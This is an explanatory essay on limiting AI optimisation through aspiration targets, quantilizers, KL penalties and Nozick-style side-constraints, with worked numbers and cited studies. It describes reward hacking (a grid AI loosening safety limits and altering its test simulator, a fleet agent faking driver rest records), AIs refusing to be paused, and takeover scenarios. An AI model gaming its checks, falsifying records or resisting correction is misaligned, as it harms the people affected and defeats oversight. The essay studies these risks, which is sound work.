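| Action | Lowest expected number | Highest expected number | Target if it takes this action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Bus | 2 | 4 | 2.5 |
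| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot first works out the range of expected totals that each action still allows. It then gives each action a target, the number in that range closest to 2.5. It picks one action whose target is no higher than 2.5 and one whose target is no lower, then chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the targets average 2.5. If the two actions are staying at home and walking, it walks with probability 5/6 and buys three apples when it does, for an expected total of 5/6 × 3 = 2.5.

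If the robot considers the bus instead, it takes the bus for certain. Its target of 2.5 apples is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4. If the bus arrives in time, the robot sets a new target a quarter of the way from 3 to 6 apples, which is 3.75. The bus has a two-thirds chance of arriving in time, and 2/3 × 3.75 is 2.5, the same as the original target.

Heitzig and colleagues prove that this method always produces the right expected total if the target is achievable and the robot's model of the world is correct. The proof covers tasks with a finite number of situations, none of which can occur twice.

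An expected total is a weak guarantee by itself, because an AI with a target of 60 units in the 100-unit world could take all 100 with a probability of 60% and otherwise take none. Heitzig and colleagues warn that an AI that had to restore the Earth's average temperature to its pre-industrial level could randomise between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect. Their method therefore lets the agent choose intermediate actions, and they plan to add stricter kinds of aspiration. For example, a household might require both an average stock of 26 apples and a probability of at least 95% that 8 billion people survive the shopping trip.

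*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to several quantities at once. For example, an agent might have to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for no more than one euro each. Many courses of action would satisfy this, so the agent has some freedom to choose among them.

An agent that settles for good enough has some freedom in choosing its actions, and Dima and colleagues suggest using that freedom to make it safer. The agent could favour actions close to what people normally do in similar tasks. It could also avoid situations where it could make the world very unpredictable, through a fault or on purpose. Such criteria might discourage a robot from seizing the orchard without a specific rule against it. Dima and colleagues advise against maximising or minimising the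 criteria, since that could bring back the problems of maximisation. Their agent would instead choose partly at random, favouring actions that score well. They also think a random action is very unlikely to be harmful in some special way. That is more plausible for a single small step than for a whole plan, as the steering wheel comparison suggests.

*Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* assumes that developers write the decision rule directly into the system rather than letting it emerge from training, which rules out building the whole agent as a single large neural network. This requirement would be hard to meet, and so would keeping the system from causing other agents, such as helpers, to maximise. A footnote suggests adding a rule against causing other agents to maximise, but describes this as beyond the project's present scope.

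Related work makes human power part of the AI's objective. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes an AI that favors actions that increase people's power to achieve their own goals, but doesn't always choose the one that increases it most. The paper finds many desirable incentives in this design, but the AI might also manipulate people's beliefs or refuse to let them pause it if doing so increased human power overall. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) develops a measure that gives most weight to the least powerful people. Under its assumptions, taking away one person's last bit of power can outweigh any gain in power to a limited number of others. An AI whose objective included this measure would have a reason to leave people room to run their own lives, which neither a threshold nor a target for apples provides.

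### The dispute over lazy AI

Yudkowsky and Soares treat settling for good enough as a form of laziness. In *Can we just make it lazy?* (*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*), they argue that companies would not want a lazy AI, because users want one that works hard on their requests and companies want one that works hard at keeping users. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, makes the related point that competition may favour agents that behave like maximisers even if nobody designed them that way. It adds that reinforcement learning, the main method of training AI agents, already scores their actions with numbers.

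However, commercial pressure does not clearly favour an AI with unlimited ambitions. Someone who pays an AI to prepare a tax return wants it to be thorough, but gains nothing if it acquires vast resources to recheck the sums, and would not want to pay for them. An AI can work hard on a task and still stop when the task is done. The argument from competition is stronger for open-ended tasks, such as making as much money as possible for a company, because the company's own goal then has no limit.

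Yudkowsky and Soares also expect laziness to be hard to train. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* (If Anyone Builds It), they imagine a huge international effort to penalise an AI for trying harder than a problem requires. They predict this would give the AI only "a surface patch", which would not last as it became able to cure cancer and modify itself. Their main reason is that a drive to push the world in some direction is simpler and more stable than a drive to push it only a little, not too precisely, and without ever building anything that pushes harder.

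They present this as a recurring lesson of research on the problem, but it is a judgement about minds that nobody has built. Research on human decisions gives some reason to doubt it. Artinger and colleagues found that satisficing usually does worse than optimising when the probabilities are known but can be highly effective when they are not, so settling for good enough can be a sound strategy as well as a superficial habit. *Math for AI safety* also notes that the standard picture of a maximiser assumes unlimited computing power, which no real agent has. Still, a superintelligence would have far more knowledge and computing power than a person, so it would need shortcuts less.

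Their other argument is that a lazy AI would not stay lazy. A very lazy person who could easily create a hard-working servant might do so to avoid ever working again. Similarly, a lazy AI might find it about as easy to build such a servant as to do its job and stop. It would also have no objection to removing its own laziness, if that took little enough effort.

Whether an AI would build a servant to do its work depends on how it measures effort. A servant saves effort if the AI counts only its own work, but a tireless one is the worst possible choice if the AI also counts work done by anything it builds. To count that work, the AI would have to recognise every kind of helper and trace what each one did. Armstrong found much the same difficulty in designing an anti-optimised AI.

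Yudkowsky and Soares also use the example of a person who claims to have no great ambitions, but who might well agree to wipe out malaria if offered a friendly genie that grants wishes without nasty surprises. This shows that people who seem easily satisfied often have wishes they consider too hard to fulfil. The example is less relevant to an AI that really has reached its threshold, because it has no such wishes left.

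Even a fully satisfied AI could become dangerous by accident, though. Suppose it does 1,000 tasks, and on each there is a one in 1,000 chance that it happens to choose a plan that creates a maximiser. The chance that it creates at least one is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

and a maximiser, once created, would resist being turned back. If a preference for quiet plans reduced the chance to one in a million per task, the total would fall to about 0.1%. A satisficer does not need to want a change for this to happen, so its safety over a long period depends mostly on how it breaks ties.

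## Limiting how hard an agent optimises

Developers could give an agent a trusted pattern of behaviour, such as what a competent person would do, and limit how far it may depart from that pattern, rather than let it choose any acceptable plan. This does not change the objective, so anything the objective leaves out is still missing.

### The quantilizer

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, turned this idea into a precise rule. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, gives the example of an AI that tries to win money on the stock market with no regard for whether it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, chooses in four steps:

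1. It starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action under the trusted pattern.
2. It ranks the actions by expected utility.
3. Starting with the best, it keeps actions until their base probabilities add up to a chosen fraction *q*.
4. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

If *q* is 1, the agent simply imitates the base distribution. As *q* shrinks, it behaves more and more like a maximiser.

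Suppose the base distribution describes the manager of the paperclip factory, who would drain the town's water in one decision out of 10,000.

| Plan | Expected paperclips | Manager | Quantilizer, *q* = 10% | Quantilizer, *q* = 1% | Maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the factory as usual | 100 | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reorganise the shifts | 120 | 9% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Redesign the machines | 140 | 0.99% | 9.9% | 99% | 0% |
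| Drain the town's water | 150 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 100% |
| **Average paperclips** | | 102 | 122 | 140 | 150 |

With *q* at 1%, the AI makes nearly as many paperclips as the maximiser and leaves the town its water 99% of the time.

The general guarantee takes two lines to prove. Let *p*(*a*) be the base probability of an action and *Q*(*a*) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. Discarding the lower-ranked actions and scaling up the rest multiplies each probability by at most 1/*q*, so *Q*(*a*) ≤ *p*(*a*)/*q*. If *c*(*a*) is the harm an action does, and is never negative, then

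Σ *Q*(*a*) *c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ *p*(*a*) *c*(*a*)

The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times that of the base distribution. If the base distribution has a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe and *q* is 0.01, the quantilizer's risk is at most one in 10,000. This bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful, so it covers harms that the designers never thought to mention.

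Taylor also proved that no other rule gains more under the same limit. Carey (2019) explains in *When to use quantilization* that if no action may become more than 1/*q* times as likely as under the base distribution, an agent gains most by making the best actions as likely as the limit allows and dropping the others. A simple way to approximate this is to draw 100 plans from the base distribution and carry out the best one, which makes any particular plan at most 100 times as likely.

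### Where the guarantee runs out

The bound covers a single choice. If an AI makes 1,000 choices, each with a one-in-10,000 risk of catastrophe, the total risk is about 9.5%. For a person making 1,000 choices with a one-in-a-million risk each time, the total would be 0.1%.

The bound weakens much faster if harm takes several steps. Suppose a dangerous plan has ten steps, and a person would take each of them one time in 1,000. The person would complete the plan with a probability of 10^(−30). An AI that applied the rule afresh at every step, with *q* at 0.01, could take each step up to 100 times as often, or one time in ten. It would then complete the plan with a probability of 10^(−10), which is 10²⁰ times the person's probability.

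The AI could instead choose a whole course of action at once, which would restore the original bound. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, a forum post, extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives a reasonably fast algorithm. The extension generalises repeated quantilization under the assumption that costs are independent, which a plan to gain power gradually might violate.

An unsafe base distribution also undermines the guarantee. If the people the AI imitates would do something catastrophic one time in 100, a quantilizer with *q* at 0.01 might do it every time. An AI that imitated software engineers, for example, might find that building a more powerful AI was among their most effective plans. Errors in a learned model of people can weaken the guarantee too. If the model gives a harmful action a probability of one in 10,000 when the true figure is one in a million, the bound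 at *q* = 0.01 rises from one in 10,000 to one in 100.

The limit applies to good actions as well as bad ones. Suppose a researcher has a one in a trillion chance of finding a cure for a disease. With *q* at 0.01, the AI's chance is at most one in 10 billion. Reducing *q* to one in a trillion could let it find the cure, but its expected harm could then be a trillion times the researcher's, so the limit would provide no meaningful guarantee. A quantilizer is useful when trusted people are much more likely to succeed at a task than to cause a disaster attempting it. GreaterWrong's *Quantilization* calls the design more of a theoretical tool than something people could build in practice.

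### What counts as a catastrophe

Taylor's bound limits harm but does not estimate how much harm to expect from an agent with no such limit. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, by Marklund and colleagues, examines that question for objectives that depend only on outcomes, not on how the agent achieves them.

Their definition of catastrophe uses two reference points. One is the best average result available to an agent that knows nothing about the world or about what people want. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network, for example, falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The other is the result of very competently pursuing a goal unrelated to people's wishes, though a malicious AI could do even worse. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold between the two.

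One of their examples is an AI that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its objective counts power cuts and checks whether the software passes tests in a simulator. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the AI loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. Together, these changes put the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout. The designers could fix either loophole once they knew about it, but there are too many possible loopholes to list in advance.

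*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) later revised the reference points. The upper one is now what would happen if nobody deployed the agent, and the lower one is a course of events unrelated to people's preferences. The severity of a catastrophe is how far the agent's performance falls from the upper point towards the lower one, as a fraction of the distance between them. By this definition, an AI could cause a catastrophe without killing anyone. In a small grid-based example, the two values are about 7.8 and 0, so an agent that scores 3.9 has undone half of what people had. In another example, a Minecraft player spends a long time building a city. Randomly rearranging the blocks would destroy everything of value in it, but the player would still prefer that to a city of giant spiders.

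### How much a safe objective would have to contain

Theorem 1 in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* concerns an AI that knows its environment perfectly and maximises a fixed proxy. The theorem gives the minimum amount of information about people's preferences that the proxy must contain for performance to stay above the safety threshold.

The toy case shows where the minimum comes from. Possible outcomes are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each is safe with probability *s* and attainable with probability *t*, independently of the others. When the designers write the proxy, they know which outcomes are safe but not which ones the AI will be able to attain. The AI finds out which are attainable and brings about the one that the proxy ranks highest.

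Naming one safe outcome is therefore not enough, because the AI probably can't attain it. The designers need a contingency plan that lists about 1/*t* safe outcomes, so that at least one is likely to be within reach. If they want the result to be safe with probability *v*, the proxy must contain at least

(1/*t*) × [*v* log₂(*v*/*s*) + (1 − *v*) log₂((1 − *v*)/(1 − *s*))]

bits of information. Suppose one outcome in a million is safe and the designers want a 50% chance of safety. The expression in square brackets is then about 9 bits. If one outcome in 1,000 is attainable, the minimum is about 9,000 bits, or roughly a kilobyte. If one in a billion is attainable, it is 9 billion bits, or about 1.1 gigabytes.

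A gigabyte is not much data by the standards of modern AI, but a person's choice between two options supplies at most one bit, so collecting a gigabyte that way would take 9 billion choices. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing a single outcome for a software agent might take terabytes, and that the contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. The claim that a safe objective is impractical depends on these magnitudes, which are illustrations and not measurements.

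It also depends on the assumption that rewards are independent across outcomes. Under this assumption, learning that people hate a future in which their water is poisoned gives a system no information about whether they would hate another future that differs only in the colour of a building. Designers would then have to specify their preferences one outcome at a time, without general rules. But real preferences have a great deal of structure, and a system trained on human writing has already learned much of it.

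Marklund and colleagues answer with a second theorem. They sort outcomes into groups so that all outcomes in a group have the same reward and the rewards of different groups are independent. An AI can then generalise perfectly within a group but not at all between groups. The formula stays the same, except that *t* is now the chance that the AI can attain at least one outcome in a given group. If similar outcomes are all attainable or all unattainable, this chance is no higher than the chance of attaining a single outcome, and generalising does not reduce the amount of information needed.

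That last condition is doubtful for broad groups. The futures in which people keep their land, water and freedom vary enormously, and a powerful AI could almost certainly attain one of them. With *t* close to 1, the minimum in the example falls to about 9 bits. The difficulty then is describing the group so precisely that no terrible outcome fits the description. The grid's designers might have thought that "few power cuts" described only good outcomes. The theorem does not show how hard it would be to find a description that excludes every terrible outcome, and Marklund and colleagues leave a fuller treatment of generalisation to future work.

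The theorem also covers only objectives that designers fix in advance. An AI that kept asking people what they wanted and revised its objective to match could learn about the outcomes that turned out to be attainable, so it would not need the whole contingency plan at the start.

### Why a little optimisation can help

If designers can't supply enough information, they can limit the optimisation. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's content example already improved before it got worse, and Theorem 3, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law, gives a more general reason to expect this. It concerns an agent that chooses its probabilities *P* to maximise

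*λ* × (expected proxy reward) − KL(*P* ‖ *P*₀)

Here *P*₀ is a base distribution spread evenly over the best policies available to an agent that knows nothing, and *λ* measures the optimisation pressure. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

KL(*P* ‖ *P*₀) = Σ *P*(*a*) ln(*P*(*a*)/*P*₀(*a*))

The KL divergence of *P* from the base distribution *P*₀ is zero if the two are identical, and it grows as *P* puts more probability on things that are rare under *P*₀. The best choice for an agent limited by this divergence is to multiply the base probability of each policy by e^(*λ* × its expected proxy reward), then rescale so the probabilities add up to 1.

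According to the theorem, for any amount of information about people's preferences, however small, there is a proxy containing no more than that amount and a level of pressure at which the agent does better than the harmless, useless one. The only condition is that some base policies have a chance of being better than others. The proof uses a proxy that is a faint copy of the true reward mixed with random noise. With no pressure, the agent follows the base distribution. Because the proxy is right slightly more often than it is wrong, the first small increase in pressure shifts probability towards better policies on average.

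The gain may be tiny. Suppose one base policy is worth 1 and another is worth 0, and the proxy ranks the better one higher 51% of the time. Choosing at random gives an average of 0.5, and following the proxy gives at most 0.51.

Designers also can't use the theorem to work out how hard they can safely optimise the proxy they actually have. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate in advance the point at which optimising a proxy becomes harmful. They conclude that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation, set before anyone sees signs of trouble.

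A KL penalty limits an AI less tightly than a quantilizer does. With the factory manager as the base and *λ* at 0.1 per paperclip, the AI with the penalty makes 117 paperclips on average and drains the town's water 0.7% of the time. The quantilizer with *q* at 10% makes more paperclips and drains the water only 0.1% of the time. If draining the water yielded 1,000 paperclips instead of 150, the quantilizer would still do it 0.1% of the time, but the AI with the penalty would do it almost every time. A large enough gain can outweigh any fixed penalty on divergence, while the quantilizer's limit doesn't depend on the size of the gain.

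### Divergence penalties in language models

Developers often use this kind of penalty when they train language models. In the standard method of training on human feedback, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, a reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the language model then learns to maximise

reward − *β* × KL(current model ‖ reference model)

The reference model is often the same language model at an earlier stage of training, and a higher *β* keeps the new model closer to it. The penalty is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting errors in the reward.

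In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) measured both the benefit and the drawback. They trained two small Qwen models, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. In some runs the reward came from another small language model, which served as a judge and was easy to exploit. In others it came from fixed rules that checked the answer and its format. The table gives the percentage of test problems the models answered correctly after training.

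| Training | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model | Rules, 0.5B model | Rules, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 20.7% | 1.9% | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% | 44.2% | 72.4% |
| Gradient regularisation | 41.0% | 67.8% | 56.2% | 75.7% |

Training with the judge and no KL penalty almost destroyed the larger model's ability to solve the problems. Adding the penalty prevented this. With the more reliable rules, however, the penalty lowered the smaller model's score by about eight percentage points. Some developers have recently dropped the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, but others keep it because it makes training more stable.

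Gradient regularisation, in the last row, steers training away from places where a small change to the model would sharply change its score, rather than holding the model near its starting point. The theory is that errors in the reward often create narrow peaks. The method did best in all four columns. Ackermann and colleagues warn that it could make matters worse if a reward had a broad peak in the wrong place.

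A KL penalty does not reliably stop reward hacking either. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested four penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 when training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a weak judge. Evaluation by a stronger judge showed similar reward hacking at every weight and with no penalty.

One reason is that the KL penalty preserves the reference model's existing faults. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60% of the time, a wrong answer that the checker accepts 10% of the time, and a rejected answer the other 30%. The accepted answers earn equal rewards, so the best policy under the penalty keeps them in the same six-to-one ratio. Even if the model learns to avoid every rejected answer, it still gives the accepted wrong one 14% of the time.

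In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) tested this in a very small model that learned to multiply single digits. Each problem had its own wrong answer that the checker accepted. Ordinary training mostly suppressed these answers, because the checker rejected them on all the other problems. Raising *β* to 0.3 removed this benefit and reduced accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. When the checker accepted the same wrong answer on every problem, training without a penalty sometimes made that answer much more common. Whether a penalty helps or hurts therefore depends on whether the reference model is better than what training would otherwise produce.

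Other work finds similar trade-offs. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that an agent trained with a divergence penalty gets near-optimal results only if the reference policy or the proxy is good enough, and that loosening the penalty lets the agent exploit the proxy's errors. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that once a model trained with a KL penalty is near its optimum, making bad outputs rarer lowers its average return.

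### Whether people would keep their share

An indifferent maximiser would take people's share. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) also derives this result from a formal model. A quantilizer with the same objective would usually leave that share alone if the people it imitates usually would. But its objective gives it no reason to do so, and the plans that take the most still rank highest. In the 100-unit world, if trusted people would take the last unit in one decision out of a million, a quantilizer with *q* at 0.01 might take it in one out of 10,000, and the risk would build up with every such decision.

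This kind of limit probably helps mainly by preventing a takeover. Seizing the world would require a long series of actions that hardly any person would attempt or could complete. If an AI could be at most 100 times as likely as a trusted person to take any given course of action from start to finish, a takeover would remain very unlikely.

The penalties developers now use do not provide that guarantee. They apply during training, usually to one answer at a time, and a large reward can outweigh them. Developers then deploy the model with its parameters fixed. Marklund and colleagues leave open when such a model is safe, because it might still behave as if it were pursuing its own objective.

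If an AI took over, even a properly built quantilizer would need a base distribution for its new situation. Nobody has ever controlled the whole Solar System, so there is no record of how a trusted person behaves with that much power. The AI would have to extrapolate from people who had far less power, some of whom treated the people under their control very badly.

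## Side-constraints: acts ruled out whatever they would gain

A side-constraint such as a rule against killing could still guide an AI after a takeover because, unlike a quantilizer, it doesn't require a model of how trusted people behave.

The philosopher Robert Nozick introduced the term "side-constraints" in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, Nozick argues in the book that only a minimal state is legitimate, one that only protects rights to life, liberty, property and contract. He thought such rights limit what each agent may do, whatever anyone else does. He contrasted this with treating rights as a goal, so that everyone should try to bring about as few violations as possible.

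Suppose two faulty machines are each about to kill a person, and an AI can stop both only by killing a bystander.

| Option | People killed by anyone | People killed by the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Kill the bystander | 1 | 1 |
| Do nothing | 2 | 0 |

An AI whose goal is to minimize killings would kill the bystander, while an AI with a side-constraint against killing would do nothing, even if there were a million machines. Lecture notes for Pomona College's *PHILOSOPHY 33* discuss a similar case, in which a sheriff can save a group of people from a riot by executing an innocent man. The constraint forbids the execution but does not require the sheriff to save the group, so he can always obey it. He may still save them another way if he finds one.

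Nozick holds that killing one person is wrong even if it would prevent more killings, because each person has only one life and benefits to other people do not make up for its loss. Essential Scholars (2022), in an introduction to Nozick, traces his constraints to people's capacity to shape their lives by a plan of their own.

Nozick left open whether a constraint may give way to prevent "catastrophic moral horror". *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) criticises him for sliding from "to some extent" to "entirely", since rights might limit what people may do for the general good without being absolute. That is a fair point about ethics, but an absolute rule makes an AI harder to manipulate. If an AI may kill to save a million lives, anyone who convinces it that a million lives are at stake can get it to kill.

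A constraint could protect people even from an AI that gives them no weight. Without one, an AI with slight concern for people would spare them only if it valued them more than the stars it would lose by doing so. A constrained AI never makes that comparison, so the number of stars does not matter.

### How engineers write a limit

The usual engineering form is a constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process models a series of choices in which the next situation depends only on the present one and on what the agent does. At each step the agent receives a reward *r*. The constrained version adds a cost *c*, and the agent looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that solves

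maximise E[Σ *r*] subject to E[Σ *c*] ≤ *d*

where E means the expected value and *d* is the most cost the designers will accept.

In the paperclip factory, Plan A makes 100 paperclips, and Plan B makes 150 on average but drains the town's water. Suppose draining the water counts as 1 toward the limit *d*. With *d* at 0, the AI must choose Plan A. With *d* at 0.01, it can choose Plan B 1% of the time, which raises its average to 100.5 paperclips.

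A common way to solve such problems is to turn the limit into a price, called a Lagrange multiplier. With the price written as *μ*, the AI maximises

E[Σ *r*] − *μ* × (E[Σ *c*] − *d*)

and the designers adjust *μ* as follows:

1. The AI picks the best policy at the current price.
2. If the expected cost is above *d*, the price rises in proportion to the excess.
3. If the expected cost is below *d*, the price falls in proportion, though never below zero.
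4. The AI chooses again at the new price.

Suppose *d* is 0.01, the price starts at zero, and each round changes it by ten times the difference between the cost and the limit. Plan B is worth 50 paperclips more than Plan A, so the AI picks it while the price is below 50. Each time it does, the price rises by 9.9. After six rounds the price is 59.4 and the AI switches to Plan A, which lowers the price by 0.1 a round. When the price falls below 50, the AI picks Plan B once, which raises the price above 50 again. Over the long run it drains the water in one round out of 100, exactly as often as the limit allows.

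Unlike a fixed penalty, an adjustable one would keep rising until even a plan worth a million paperclips was no longer worthwhile. But the penalty can respond only to plans that come up while the designers are still adjusting it. If they then deploy an AI that has learned to treat the town's water as worth about 60 paperclips, a new plan worth a million will outweigh the water, because the penalty is now fixed. Jaipersaud and Creager's experiments suggest that something like this happens in at least one language model, which caused harm when its goal was important enough. A system that checked every plan against the limit before acting would avoid the problem if it predicted each plan's effects correctly.

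Under a limit on expected harm, a small chance of a huge loss also counts the same as a certain small loss. If the limit *d* is one expected death, the AI may accept a one in 8 billion chance of killing everyone alive.

If every available policy breaks the limit, the penalty for killing keeps rising forever. The reward then hardly counts, and the AI minimises the killings it expects to commit. It would kill one person today to avoid killing two tomorrow, so a constraint that the AI cannot meet becomes a goal of the kind Nozick rejected.

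### At the edge of the rule

Suppose the designers of the AI in the 100-unit world add the rule "leave people at least 1 unit". The AI takes 99 and leaves exactly 1. If the designers miscalculated and people need 1.1 units, everyone dies even though the AI kept the rule.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem explains why. A rule of this kind raises the minimum for whatever it mentions, but the AI still pushes everything outside its objective as low as it can. If people need both food and clean air and the rule covers only food, they get the minimum amount of food and no clean air.

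At the solution, the multiplier equals the AI's gain per unit of loosening in the limit. Here it is 1, because the AI gets an extra tenth of a unit if the rule reserves 0.9 for people instead of 1. An AI that would gain from a looser limit therefore has a reason to get the limit changed, or to change how compliance is measured. AI Productivity's *Benchmark Shows AI Agents Will Game Their Own Metrics When Under Pressure* describes a test in which an agent managing a fleet of trucks had to keep more than 98% of deliveries on time. The agent began to invent records of the drivers' rest, so the rest rule stayed in force but no longer protected the drivers.

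Rules also have gaps. If the designers forbid the AI from draining the reservoir, it may pump out the groundwater that feeds the reservoir and make 149 paperclips instead of 150. Yudkowsky calls this the problem of the nearest unblocked strategy. When a maximiser loses its best plan, it moves to the next best, which often does much the same harm.

Suppose 500 harmful plans beat every safe one, and the designers have a 99% chance of ruling out each. On average five survive, and the chance that none does is only about 0.7%. A maximiser will always choose one of those five, while an agent that picked at random from a million plans would almost never do so.

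The designers could close the gaps by naming the result they want, such as "the town must have water". But the AI would then have to ensure that result, and it might seize the whole river to protect the supply. They could instead list the acts the AI may perform and forbid everything else. That is much safer, but the AI could then do only what its designers had already thought of.

### Acts that might break the rule

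Almost everything an AI could usefully do has some chance of killing someone. An ambulance it sends to a patient might hit a pedestrian. If a rule against killing forbids every act with any chance of causing a death, the AI can do almost nothing. Giving a killing infinite negative value leads to the same result, because even a tiny probability of an infinite loss is an infinite expected loss.

A rule could instead forbid an act only when the chance of a violation is above some threshold. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith tested this fix in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and only shooting him will stop him. The rule forbids killing an innocent person, so shooting him would violate it if he has no idea of the danger, but not if he means to kill the ten. If the threshold is 5% and there is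 a 4% chance that he is innocent, the rule permits shooting him.

Now suppose there are two such skiers on different slopes, each threatening ten people and each with an independent 4% chance of being innocent. The rule permits either shot. But the chance that at least one of the skiers is innocent is

1 − 0.96² ≈ 7.8%

so the rule forbids shooting both. Someone who does only what the rule permits, one shot at a time, ends up doing what it forbids. Jackson and Smith concluded that absolutist theories have serious trouble with uncertainty.

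A defender of the rule can reply that it protects people one at a time. Neither skier runs more than a 4% risk of being killed while innocent, and neither has a complaint about what happens to the other. This reply is reasonable for a person making two decisions but less reassuring for an AI making a million. If each decision carries an independent one-in-a-million chance of killing someone, the chance of at least one death is about 63%.

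The alternative is to give the AI a single allowance of risk for everything it does, like the limit *d* in a constrained decision process. If the allowance is 0.001 expected deaths and each ambulance trip has a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone, the AI must stop after 1,000 trips, even though the next patient needs an ambulance as much as the last one did. If 1,000 copies of the AI each have their own allowance, together they are allowed to cause one expected death.

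A maximiser would also treat any unused allowance as waste. If it would gain greatly from one particular person's death, it could stop running ambulances and use the allowance this frees up to kill that person with a probability of one in 1,000. The designers could forbid intended killings outright and apply the allowance only to accidents, but they would then have to know what the AI intends.

### Harm allowed and harm through others

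Nozick's constraints cover what an agent does and leave out what it lets happen. For an AI that ran the whole economy, that difference could decide whether people live. Suppose everyone depends on the AI's trucks for food, and people starve when it decides to use the trucks for something else. Whether the AI has killed them depends on whether stopping the deliveries counts as an attack or as the end of a service. If the AI has any freedom in how it interprets the rule, it gains by choosing the interpretation that lets it redirect the trucks.

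Extending the rule to every death the AI could prevent would go too far. About 60 million people die each year, and an AI that had to save as many of them as possible could use any amount of resources. It might also keep people away from roads and mountains. And if two people were drowning in different places, it might be unable to save both, so it would break the rule whatever it did. A narrower extension would hold the AI responsible for people who depend on it because of something it did, such as taking over their farms.

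An AI that is forbidden to kill could build a machine without that rule. Taken literally, the rule would not apply, because the new machine does the killing. Criminal law treats people who hire killers as guilty too, and a rule for an AI could likewise forbid it to cause or assist a killing by another person or machine.

It is hard to decide which contributions to harm the constraint should cover. An AI that sells steel to a million customers will almost certainly supply someone who makes a weapon. If every contribution counts, the AI can't trade at all. If only contributions it knows about count, a maximiser has a reason not to find out what its customers are doing. Designers could require it to investigate whenever a customer looked suspicious, but they would then have to define "suspicious" well enough to leave no profitable loophole.

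### From "do not kill" to room to live well

An AI that obeyed "do not kill" perfectly could still put everyone in shelters and prevent all births. Within about 120 years nobody would be left, which would count as extinction under Redwood Research's definition.

Nozick's full list of rights would protect people better. An AI that respected people's liberty and property could not confine them or take their farms. But nobody owns the Sun, so enclosing it would not take anyone's property. Nozick covers such cases by requiring that someone who claims an unowned thing not leave others worse off than if they were still free to use it. For example, a person may not take over the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever he likes for the water. By the same reasoning, an AI could enclose the Sun only if it left a gap for Earth or supplied people with equally good light.

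The table adds one protection at a time and shows what an indifferent maximiser might still do.

| Rule | What the AI could still do | Likely outcome for people |
|---|---|---|
| Do not kill | Keep everyone in shelters and prevent births | Confinement, then extinction |
| Also do not confine or sterilise anyone | Take the farmland and most of the sunlight, and hand out rations | Survival in poverty |
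| Also leave people the Earth, its sunlight and its climate | Take everything else, and steer what people believe and want | Comfort without power |
| Also do not manipulate people | Take everything beyond Earth | Comfort without power, but with more freedom |
| Also do not seize power or resist correction | Expand only as far as people agree | Flourishing with control is possible |

Each added rule is harder to define. It is usually clear whether someone is dead, but much harder to tell whether people have made up their own minds after years of conversation with a superintelligence. For an AI that had already taken over, the best compromise is probably to reserve the Earth, with its sunlight and climate, for humans and to ban killing, confinement and sterilisation. People would have room to live well, and most violations would be easy to recognise.

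Such a rule would bind only the AI that had it. In a race against a rival with no such rule, the AI would fall behind by limiting its industry on Earth, and it would have no duty to protect people from the winner.

### The limits that AI companies write down

Two leading AI companies publish firm limits for their models, although the documents that contain them rely mostly on judgement. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith describe the character and values that Anthropic wants its general-access Claude models to have. They generally prefer good values to strict rules, because rules can lead to bad results in situations that their writers did not foresee. They favour firm rules where mistakes would be very severe, where a model's judgement may not be reliable enough, or where the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation.

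For example, the resulting "hard constraints" forbid Claude from giving significant help with a biological weapons attack or assisting a flagrant and illegitimate seizure of power. Another forbids it from taking part in an attempt to kill or disempower most of humanity. If a powerful AI reliably kept that last constraint, it would not take over, and the question of what it would leave for people afterwards would not arise.

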